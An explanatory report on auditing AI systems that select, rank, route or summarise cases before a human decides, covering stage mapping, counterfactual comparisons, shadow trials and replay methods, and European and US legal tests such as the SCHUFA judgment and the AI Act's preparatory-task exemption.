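# Auditing AI systems that select, rank, route or summarise cases before a human decides

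## How an AI system shapes decisions it does not make

Organisations that handle cases in bulk, such as hospitals and benefits offices, use AI systems to prepare decisions that people then make. The system may choose which job applications a recruiter reads, or write the summary a caseworker reads before opening the file. Auditing such a system means finding out how this preparation affected the outcome, which requires different methods from testing a model or checking a decision-maker's work.

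A case passes through a pipeline, which is a series of stages. An AI system runs at least one stage, and a human runs a later one. A stage is any step that can drop, move, label or describe a case. The reviewer is the person who decides the case after the AI system has handled it, whatever their job title.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, traces seven stages between a vacancy and a hire. An employer sends in the vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns it into search keywords. A platform runs the search and returns filtered profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews from it. The employer makes the final decision, but only about people who remain after the keyword search, the platform's filtering and the analyst's shortlisting. The audit found no feedback loop that would reveal discriminatory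 outcomes at the end of the process.

### Four things an AI stage can do

An AI system can select which cases a reviewer sees. A hiring tool does this when it forwards 30 of 400 applications to a recruiter, and so does a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, for officials to check.

An AI system can rank cases without removing any, as when software moves a suspicious chest X-ray to the top of a radiologist's list.

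An AI system can route a case to a track with more or less scrutiny, or to a particular kind of reviewer. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) does this with applications for a visitor record, a document that lets a visitor stay longer. According to the department's web page *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool automatically approves the eligibility of "routine" applications and sends the others to an officer for review. An officer then runs the background checks and makes the final decision on every application, and can overturn the tool's approval.

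Finally, it can summarise, as when a language model condenses the transcript of an asylum interview for the official who will decide the claim.

One system often does several of these things, and the categories overlap. If a ranked list has more cases than a reviewer can get through in a working day, the ranking also selects which cases get reviewed that day, even if its designers don't call it selection.

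### Four ways the influence travels

The most direct effect is that some cases never reach a human. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, assessed an AI recruitment tool for a municipality that had not yet started using it, and described three ways to fit it into the hiring process. In the lightest version, the tool only takes in applications and checks the mandatory requirements, and people assess everyone who passes. In the middle version, the tool also scores and ranks the candidates, and a selection meeting works from its ranking. In the heaviest version, a cut-off (the score or rank at which treatment of a case changes) replaces the meeting. People then assess only the candidates above the cut-off, and those below it are eliminated "unseen by any human assessor".

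Brännström and colleagues based their analysis on process diagrams, before anyone had used the tool to hire. That hardly matters for the heaviest version, since reviewers can't reinstate a candidate they never see. The claim about the middle version is more of a prediction. Brännström and colleagues expect members of the meeting to rely on the ranking, because they no longer arrive with their own scores, and because accepting the ranking takes no effort while departing from it means reading each candidate's full record. That is plausible, but only a study of actual meetings could confirm it.

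A system that selects cases can also be mistaken for one that only detects them. The US Department of Homeland Security does not class its AI surveillance towers on the border as high-impact, reasoning that they only alert agents to things the AI has learned to detect. In an opinion piece, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) objects that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where agents go.

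Other cases reach a reviewer, but late. The delay itself can harm someone waiting for a benefit or a diagnosis, even if the decision is right. The reviewer may also be more tired by then, or facing a deadline.

Routing also affects how closely staff examine each case. If two applications contain the same flaw, and one goes down a fast track while the other gets a full manual review, the second applicant is more likely to run into trouble, and the office will record more flaws on the track where its staff looked harder. Whether the track also influences the reviewer's judgment is disputed in Canada. IRCC describes a second tool, which sorts study permit applications into bins for officers with the right expertise, as working "without influencing their decisions". In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that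 officers who receive a file with a high-risk flag become more likely to look for reasons to refuse it. Neither side offers a measurement. The study behind that article, *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), compared the department's own impact assessment with Reddit discussions among applicants. It documents how little applicants can find out about the triage, but not how the triage affects decisions.

The last way a system can shape a decision is by describing the case. A reviewer who works from a summary sees the case as the summary presents it. Facts the summary omits are still in the file, but the reviewer needs a reason to look for them. Moayyed points to internal figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application, and at that pace any note at the top of a file may be most of what an officer reads. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*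 (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor notes that even when a human makes the final decision, software that offers suggestions or "filtered options" may already have steered or narrowed it in ways the human does not notice.

### A benefits office with known numbers

An invented example, used throughout, makes these effects easier to count. A benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 500 contain a serious error. The officers have time to review 1,000 claims, so an AI system picks the 1,000 that look most likely to contain an error, ranks them and writes a summary of each. Those 1,000 include 300 of the claims with serious errors, and the officers find 270 of those 300. No officer opens the other 9,000 claims, which include the remaining 200 with serious errors.

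| | With a serious error | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for review | 300 (officers find 270) | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not selected | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| All claims | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that need attention. In this office it is 500 in 10,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of the cases a stage passed on that needed attention, here 300 in 1,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of the cases needing attention that a stage passed on. The selection stage passed on 300 of 500, so its recall is 60%.

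The fourth quantity is the recall of the whole pipeline, which is the share of all errors that someone eventually found. Here it is 270 of 500, or 54%. It equals the recall of selection multiplied by the officers' success rate (60% × 90%). Because the two rates multiply, even officers who found every error in the selected cases could not raise the total above 60%.

Real offices seldom publish enough data to fill in such a table. Michigan uses an AI tool to look for mistakes in food-aid cases before staff approve them. Blake reports in the Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, and that officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. These totals are not enough to calculate the tool's precision or recall.

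### How limited time turns a score into an outcome

Whether a risk score sends a case to a human depends on how many cases staff can review and which other cases come in. In the benefits office, the claim ranked 1,000th goes to an officer and the claim ranked 1,001st does not, though their scores may be almost identical. The cutoff is there because the office has only enough officers to review 1,000 claims. If a fifth of them fell ill, another 200 claims would go unread, with no change to the model or the claims. The same claim, with the same score, can also be above the cutoff in a quiet month and below it in a month when many riskier claims come in.

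Organisations usually install such systems because of this kind of shortage. Michigan's health department can review only a relatively small number of food-aid cases by hand, its chief operating officer told state senators (Michigan Advance, *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). Its AI tool is meant partly to direct staff to the cases most likely to contain a payment error.

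Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, put the relation between scores and staff into a formula. An agency wants to reach the worst-off fraction β of a population, but can screen only a fraction α. It predicts an outcome for each person, such as income, and screens those with the lowest predictions. The value of the prediction system is then

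V(α, f; β) = Pr[ f(x) ≤ t(α) | Y ≤ t(β) ]

Here f(x) is the predicted outcome for a person with characteristics x, Y is that person's actual outcome, and t(α) and t(β) are the cut-offs for the two fractions. V is the share of people in need whom the ranking places within the staff's capacity, which is recall at a given capacity. In the benefits office, α is 10%, β is 5% and V is 60%.

V depends on both capacity and prediction, so an agency can raise it by hiring staff or by improving its predictions. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared the two options in a statistical model. If the predictor explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes, and the agency can screen no more people than are in need, a small increase in capacity raises V at least as much as an equally small increase in the variation explained. They found the same general pattern in the records of several hundred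 thousand German jobseekers.

That result does not carry over directly to the benefits office, which can review twice as many claims as contain errors. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also assume that screening the wrong person does no harm. That assumption is reasonable when screening leads to an offer of help, but much less reasonable when it delays a payment to one of the 700 people whose claims were selected but contained no errors.

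### What the usual checks miss

When few claims are faulty, an AI system's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, mostly reflects how many sound claims it leaves alone. In the benefits office, the selection model is right about the 300 faulty claims it picked and the 8,800 sound ones it left alone, so its accuracy is 91%. A model that picked nothing would be right about all 9,500 sound claims and reach 95% without finding any errors.

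Precision and recall correct that fault, but they still describe only the model's output. What reaches a reviewer also depends on the rules around the model. For *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight plausible set-ups that varied the instructions, the examples or the form of the answer. Accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight set-ups, under which any output with a confidence score below 0.99 would go to a human. The rule would have referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up.

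Part of that spread may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, since in some set-ups the score could come from a point in the text before the model had reached its answer. The referrals were also hypothetical, and no reviewer took part. Even so, an agency that chose among the eight set-ups by accuracy would not have known that one would send its staff about 45 times as many cases as another.

Checking the final decisions fails for a different reason, which is that it covers only the claims officers reviewed. An auditor who rechecked all 1,000 reviewed claims would find the 30 errors that the officers missed, and could accurately report that officers catch nine errors in ten. The auditor would not find the 200 errors among the unselected claims, because no officer made a decision on those claims. These 200 make up most of the 230 errors that the pipeline misses, and they are missed before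 a human is involved.

The office's own records don't show how many errors the unselected claims contain either. They show 270 errors in 1,000 reviewed claims, and would show the same if the unselected claims contained 2,000 errors instead of 200. Re-reading the files can confirm that the officers missed 30 errors, but not why they missed them. The AI system's summary may have left out an important payslip, or the officer might have overlooked it even if the summary had included it.

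### Influence as a comparison

To separate those two explanations, an auditor has to ask what would have happened otherwise. From here on, "influence" means the difference between what happened to a case and what would have happened under a stated alternative to the AI stage. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues for evaluating prediction tools this way, by comparing what happens with and without the tool for a given decision-maker and a specific case.

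An AI system's influence can only be measured against a stated alternative, and the result depends on which alternative is chosen. If the benefits office drew its 1,000 claims at random, it would expect 50 of them to contain an error at a base rate of 5%, and officers who catch 90% of errors would find 45. With the AI stage they find 270, which is 225 more a month. If the office instead hired enough officers to read all 10,000 claims, they would find 450 at the same 90% rate, which is 180 more than with the AI stage.

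Both calculations also assume that officers catch 90% of errors no matter how the claims reach them, which is doubtful. An officer who knows that a model picked out a claim may check it more closely, and one who sees nineteen sound claims for every faulty one may start to skim.

The AI system sends fewer people with sound claims to review than a random draw would, but they are mostly different people. Each month 700 of them go through a review, compared with about 950 under a random draw. Only about 70 of the 700 would have come up in the random draw, so the other 630 are reviewed because of the AI system.

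## Mapping the stages and choosing the comparison

An audit starts with a list of every stage in the pipeline. The AI model is usually only one of them. Plain rules, default settings, time limits and filters that staff apply by hand can also drop, delay or redirect a case before or after the model runs. For each stage, the auditor records what goes in, what comes out, the cut-off, the capacity, the owner, and what happens to cases that fail.

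For the invented benefits office, the map might look like this:

| Stage (owner) | In | Out | Cut-off and capacity | Cases that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online form (digital team) | Claimants' answers | 10,000 complete claims a month | 30 days to finish; no limit on numbers | The form closes and the claimant starts again |
| Scoring (data team) | 10,000 claims | A risk score for each | None | A claim with missing data gets a default score of zero |
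| Exemptions (policy team) | Scored claims | Claims still open to review | Exempt if under £50 a month, or checked in the past year | Paid without review |
| Selection (operations manager) | Claims still open to review | 1,000 claims | The 1,000 highest scores, set by officers' time | Paid without review |
| Ranking and summaries (data team) | 1,000 claims | An ordered queue, with a summary of each claim | None | The officer gets the file without a summary |
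| Review (head of claims) | The queue | A decision on each claim | 1,000 a month | Claims still unread at the end of the month are paid |

A claim can go unreviewed here because it got the default score, was exempt, scored too low, or was still waiting when the month ended. The case file may look the same in all four situations, showing that the office paid the claim and no officer opened it. Retraining the model would not help catch a faulty claim that the £50 exemption had excluded from review. People whose forms timed out are not among the 10,000, so no rate calculated from that total includes them.

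Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published part of such a map. Its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, covers a model that estimates the probability that a request for an advance on a first benefit payment is fraudulent. The record names the owner, the input (live claim data) and the next step, in which an employee reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it. It also states that a claimant who is refused can ask again and that the underlying benefit claim continues separately. But DWP withholds how widely the model is used, and the record gives no cut-off for high risk, so an outsider cannot work out how many people the model sends for review.

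Rules written by staff are easy to overlook. The tool that approves the eligibility of routine visitor-visa applications to Canada uses rules developed by officers as well as analytics, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the applicants who get streamlined processing include certain people whom Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years. A criterion like past approval could sit entirely outside the statistical model, in which case a test of the model would miss it.

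The written procedure can also differ from what people do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a tool built on GPT-4o and used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of likely errors. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged. The warning was meant to come before treatment, but some clinicians were used to writing up visits afterwards, so it could appear after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda learned of such problems by working with its clinicians. When its staff watched clinicians at every clinic, they also found that responses were arriving too slowly, which testing had not revealed.

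The Penda tool had no numerical cut-off either. Penda set the threshold for a red warning through the prompt's wording and examples, making the threshold tighter for missing vital signs and looser for incomplete patient histories. For a tool like this, the auditor has to record the prompt as the cut-off.

### How often auditors look beyond the model

Few published audits look at a whole system in this way. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed AI audits that examine how a system's parts fit together, or how the system fits its surroundings. The review began with 4,259 records, including 1,443 duplicates, and ended with 58 documents. Of these, 65.5% proposed an approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one, 51.7% covered the environment in which the system operates, and 6.9% assessed oversight, meaning who has the authority to decide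 and whether they exercise it. Some documents that claimed to audit a system measured only its model.

These figures describe publications, so they don't measure how often hospitals or benefits agencies audit whole pipelines. Many internal audits are never published, and the database searches date from November 2024. Davis and colleagues also cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues, in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. This is consistent with the publication figures, but it counts available measures rather than audits.

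### Choosing the alternative

With a map of the stages, an auditor can replace "does the AI influence decisions?" with a question specific enough to answer. The auditor names the stage to change, what would replace it, and the outcome to count. For example, the auditor could ask how many more serious errors officers find each month than they would if the office drew its 1,000 claims at random.

Suppose that, before it had the AI system, the office reviewed the 1,000 largest claims, and that 150 of them contained a serious error. If officers always find 90% of the errors put in front of them, the same AI system gets all of these results:

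| Alternative | Errors officers would find | Difference the AI makes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, and no reviews | 0 | +270 |
| Random selection of 1,000 | 45 | +225 |
| Previous rule: the 1,000 largest claims | 135 | +135 |
| Same AI with ranking switched off | 270 | 0 |
| No AI, and officers review every claim | 450 | −180 |
| Same AI with summaries switched off | Unknown | Unknown |

The table lists "No AI" twice because it isn't a full alternative until someone says what the staff would do instead. The zero for ranking depends on the outcome chosen. Officers get through all 1,000 claims by the end of the month in any order, so the ranking affects how long each claimant waits but not how many errors officers find. The last row can't be calculated because it depends on how officers read a file without a summary.

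The choice of alternative depends on the audit's purpose. An office deciding whether to keep the system should compare it with what it would realistically go back to, probably the previous rule. Comparing the system with random selection is a good test of whether its scores carry any information, but hardly any office would select cases at random in practice. If a claimant complains about a late payment, the relevant comparison is with the same claim going through without review.

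DWP's figures for its advances model also depend on the comparison. The model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group, while the invented office's model is six times as effective. DWP mixes the random referrals with the model's, and does not give employees a risk rating or tell them which referrals came from the model. The threefold difference should therefore come from which requests the model picked, not from employees being more suspicious of them. Legitimate requests that the model flagged took a median of one day longer than requests approved automatically, but the delay was roughly the same as that from DWP's other fraud controls.

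DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same system, lists two other alternatives that the department rejected: doing nothing, and making everyone prove their circumstances before payment. The second is close to DWP's earlier practice of requiring every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment. DWP calls the targeted approach more efficient, but gives no figures comparing the fraud the model finds with the fraud found at those appointments.

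The model looks less impressive when its results are measured in money. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to MPs from the department's top official, who put the direct saving at under £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them. Wider improvements to controls had prevented considerably more fraud. Even the £5 million figure attributes all those rejections to the model. If "three times as effective" means three times as many rejections per referral, and the ratio held throughout, the same number of random referrals would have led to about 2,300 rejections.

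Auditors can also ask what the human adds. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared staff working alone with staff who had an algorithm's help, and estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone which children to screen in for further attention. For that estimate, the researchers had to make assumptions about children whom staff had screened out but the algorithm would have screened in, and they chose ones that favoured the algorithm. Assuming realistic effects of being screened in, children still did slightly better when staff and algorithm worked together than when the algorithm decided alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

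### Shadow running

Some comparisons need data on what a system would do, collected before it affects anyone. In shadow running, which hospitals call a silent trial, the system scores live cases but nobody deciding them sees the scores. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running such trials in pathology. Three institutions used it to test a model that predicts a cancer mutation from tissue images. The model is not updated during the trial, and the software records which cases it picked up, which runs failed and how long results took. A test on old records can easily miss such failures, because someone has already found the right cases and organised the data.

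The drop in performance can be large. *The silent trial* reports on a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC (the probability that it scores a random affected infant above a random unaffected one) was 0.90 in earlier testing but 0.50 on live cases, which is no better than chance. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

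Shadow running can also expose a test that used information not yet available at the time of prediction. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models inside medical records, warns of test sets that exclude patients for reasons nobody could have known when the prediction was made. The benefits office would make this mistake if it tested its model only on claims that were never withdrawn, because it cannot know when it scores a claim whether the claimant will later withdraw it.

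If the office ran its model in shadow while officers still reviewed the 1,000 largest claims, an auditor could see which claims the model would have picked. For claims that both methods picked, the auditor could also check the score against the officer's finding. But officers would not have opened the claims that only the model picked, or reacted to a score or a summary. Campanella and colleagues state that their software does not establish clinical effectiveness, which ultimately requires a study in which the model affects care.

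Penda used shadow running during such a study. Half its clinicians had the tool, and for the other half it ran without showing them anything. Early on, the two groups left a red warning unresolved in a similar share of visits. After Penda made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians to use it, that share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the shadow group. The shadow group had neither the tool nor the coaching, so the result can't be credited to the software alone. The share of unresolved warnings is also the tool's own measure of quality. Better evidence comes from outside physicians who rated the visits without knowing which group they came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

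The Penda data also show that shadow results can go out of date. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in under three months, but it stayed at 45–50% in the shadow group. Korom and colleagues infer that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered warnings. An auditor who used a shadow run before the launch to forecast the number of warnings would have overestimated it.

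There is a good case for keeping the old method running after a launch. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a new algorithm replaces COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, in parole decisions. If the new algorithm recommends releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, reviewers will blame it. But if it keeps someone in prison who would have committed a serious crime after being released under COMPAS, nobody finds out. Using both tools reveals the old one's mistakes too. The benefits office could get part of this benefit with little work by recording each month which claims its old rule would have picked, though it would still have to review some of them to learn whether they contained errors.

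### Replay

In a replay, the auditor uses stored cases, changes an earlier stage and reruns every later stage that depends on it. If the office dropped its £50 exemption, some small claims with high scores would enter the top 1,000 and push others out. An auditor who added the small claims to the old list without rerunning the selection stage would have more than 1,000 claims, which is more than the officers could have reviewed.

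Testing one stage at a time can miss the effect of rules that overlap. For example, both exemptions apply to a claim for £40 a month that has a high score and that an officer checked six months ago. If an auditor removes only one exemption, the other still keeps the claim from review, so testing them one at a time would show no effect from either.

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to handle such overlaps, developed for recommender systems. Before the audit, the reviewing body writes down the disputed event, the controls it may question, their owners, the one permitted alternative for each control, and the stages to rerun. Li and colleagues call this an accountability contract. The software then replays every combination of controls.

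Let y₀ be what actually happened, and Y(W) what happens when the controls in a set W are switched to their alternatives. A control c, which is not in W, is responsible if some W exists for which

Y(W) = y₀ and Y(W ∪ {c}) ≠ y₀

Changing only the controls in W does not change the outcome, but also changing c reverses it. If the smallest such W contains κ controls, c's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + κ). A control that changes the outcome by itself scores 1. For the £40 claim, each exemption scores ½.

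In one of their examples, the film *Mary Poppins* was missing from a user's ten recommendations. Nine search routes each nominated up to 200 films, a fusion step merged the nominations and kept 200, and a ranking model chose the final ten. *Mary Poppins* came 15th. One route had never nominated the film, and switching off that route alone made no difference. But when three other routes were already off, switching it off moved the film up to sixth. The route had been supporting competing films, which kept *Mary Poppins* out of the 200. The route's degree of responsibility is ¼.

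Across 258,809 such incidents in three datasets, tests that switched off one control at a time found between 0.36% and 7.45% of the pairings of an incident with a responsible control. These rates are low largely because the definition includes routes that matter only after three others have been removed. A claimant who wants to know whether a particular rule prevented a review of their case may reasonably care more about the result of testing one control at a time.

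The contract also limits what an audit can find. Between 89.80% and 97.56% of the missing items stayed missing under every permitted change. The permitted changes mostly switched routes off, and none altered the ranking model, which Li and colleagues reran but did not audit. An agency that wrote its own contract could leave out the stage most likely to be at fault and truthfully report that no listed control was responsible.

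Replay also requires software that gives the same output every time. A language model may word a summary differently on each run, so an auditor would need to save the original text and examine several new versions. Human review is harder to replay, because an officer can't unread a claim and a colleague may judge it differently. When two physicians rated the same Penda visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replay can show that a claim would have reached an officer without the £50 exemption, but other methods, such as a randomised trial, are needed to find out whether the officer would have found the error.

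## When a preparatory step counts as a decision in law

Many legal duties apply only if an AI system made a decision or had enough influence on one. Suppliers and agencies often argue that their system only prepares decisions, since a person signs off on them. European and American rules differ on how much influence is enough, so an auditor needs to know which rule applies before choosing what to measure.

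### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading European case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the private German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan, and sends the score to banks and other clients. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

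Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a credit score were only a preparatory act, Article 22 could apply to a lender's refusal of a loan but not to the score.

The Court answered that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. OQ could not have used that right against SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision. The lender could not have provided the information either, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates a score.

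The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated, so the remaining question was how the score affected the person. On this, the Court relied on the premise that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

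Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and each exception requires safeguards. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid authorisation, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their production.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a compromise draft among member states had dropped the change.

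### What would show that someone "draws strongly" on a score

The Court set no percentage. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders use the scores. Someone will have to supply that evidence in the next case.

The most direct evidence is how often a low score leads to a bad outcome. If a bank refuses 96 of the 100 applications that score below its cut-off, that looks like "almost all cases". An auditor would also want to know what else the loan officers read, whether they had authority to approve a low-scoring applicant, and what happened in the four cases they approved.

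A high refusal rate does not show that the score changed many outcomes. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 low-scoring applicants, but its officers would have refused 90 without seeing a score. The score then accounts for six refusals. Another bank might refuse only 60 of 100 low-scoring applicants, but would have refused just 10 without the score. There the score accounts for 50 refusals, yet the bank plainly does not refuse "almost all" low-scoring applicants. The Court did not ask what lenders would have done without a score, so the first bank fits its reasoning better, although the score changed far more outcomes at the second. An auditor should report both the refusal rate and the number of refusals due to the score.

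The answer also depends on which decision the auditor examines. In the invented benefits office, officers find serious errors in 270 of the 1,000 claims they review, so selection is far from leading to an adverse finding in almost all cases. But the score largely determines which claims are reviewed. A claimant who argued that selection for review was itself the decision would have to show that the review had a significant effect. That would be difficult if the review delayed payment by a day, and much easier if it left the claimant without money for two months.

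A hiring tool that rejects everyone below a cut-off is a simpler case, because no one reviews the score afterwards, so there is no need to ask how strongly a reviewer relied on it. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It lists uses that it classes as high-risk, in areas that include employment, essential public benefits, credit and migration, and imposes duties on them such as human oversight and logging. Under Article 6(3), the provider (the company or body that develops the system or puts its name on it) can exempt a system from the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions:

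- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of something a human has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

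A system on the high-risk list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. This probably rules out an exemption for most systems that score applicants or claimants, whatever a human does afterwards.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the four conditions narrowly. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by adding a human reviewer. The reviewer's role is relevant only as evidence that the system's task meets one of the conditions.

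Scores, rankings and document labels such as "useful" or "less useful" are likely to fall outside the "narrow procedural task" condition, because assigning them means judging material that matters to the decision. In the Commission's example, software may scan a visa file, convert it to text, sort the documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but may not hide documents, rank them by merit or suggest what the officer should do next.

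The draft treats the preparatory condition similarly. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines could qualify because it offers only general information, but one that makes a recommendation on the particular case or evaluates it does not. An AI summary of a claimant's file is harder to classify. It may recommend nothing, but it is about a particular claimant, and if it leaves out a payslip it can affect the substance of the officer's decision. The Act's preamble describes an exempt system as one that has no such effect.

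Splitting a system into parts does not by itself exempt those parts either. If several AI components jointly have a material influence on an individual decision, the European Commission would classify them as one system. The benefits office could not exempt its summaries by buying its scoring, ranking and summaries as three products. A component can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output does not feed into the examination of the case. An auditor's map of the pipeline is good evidence on that point because it records where each output goes.

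To decide whether a task is preparatory, the Commission's draft looks at the task's role and its "proximity to the final human decision". Proximity is a poor test for selection systems, because a cut-off at the start of a hiring process is far from the final decision, yet it prevents the applicants it removes from reaching that decision. The rules on scores and profiling should cover most such cut-offs, but they may not cover everything that keeps a case from a reviewer. For instance, the draft suggests that a system which flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them could be exempt. If it flags a complete form by mistake and the claimant gives up, no officer will see the claim.

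The two European tests also require different evidence. The SCHUFA test concerns what lenders actually do with a score. Under the AI Act, the provider assesses its own system before launch, based on its intended use. If reviewers were later found to follow a "preparatory" tool in 98% of cases, its classification would not change automatically, but the finding could give the authorities reason to examine it. They can order the provider to comply, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. An agency can also take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, for example by using a document sorter to choose which claimants to investigate.

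The European Commission's guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind courts. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* gave 23 June as the deadline for comments and said there was no formal timeline for adoption. The deadline later moved to 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), which also warned that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports in its blog post *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

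The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The regulation did not change the four conditions. It simplified the registration of exempt systems but kept it mandatory, so an auditor will be able to look up which systems a provider has exempted.

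Some older systems have more time to comply. Under the transitional rules the European Commission describes in the draft, the duties apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### A fair total does not excuse an unfair stage

US employment law has a legal test that does not depend on who or what made the decision. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written test. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The agency then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%). It argued that the written test could not be challenged because Black candidates had the higher promotion rate in the end.

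The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority held that the law protects each individual's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did nothing for those the test had excluded. The employer could still defend the test by showing that it was job-related. The dissenting justices replied that claims of this kind rest on statistics about groups, so an employer should be able to rebut them with the result for the group as a whole.

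*Teal* still matters to auditors of hiring pipelines because an employer that reports only the final hires may miss an unlawful stage. Under a related rule that Congress added to the statute in 1991, a claimant must generally identify the particular practice that causes a disparity, but can challenge the whole process if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Records that separate the stages therefore affect what a claimant has to prove. Measuring the disparity at each stage is a separate task.

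The ruling concerned a pass-or-fail test, so it applies most clearly to a cut-off and less clearly to a ranking that a recruiter is free to ignore. It is also an employment law ruling, so a benefits claimant would need a different legal basis. Federal enforcement has weakened too. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. The order did not repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue.

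### How much influence is enough in US rules

American rules on automated decisions vary widely in how much a system must influence a decision before they apply. They also change often, so the wording here reflects each rule as of its date.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a bias audit of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer could therefore avoid the audit requirement by giving an AI score 30% of the weight and two other criteria 35% each, even though the score would determine many choices between closely matched candidates.

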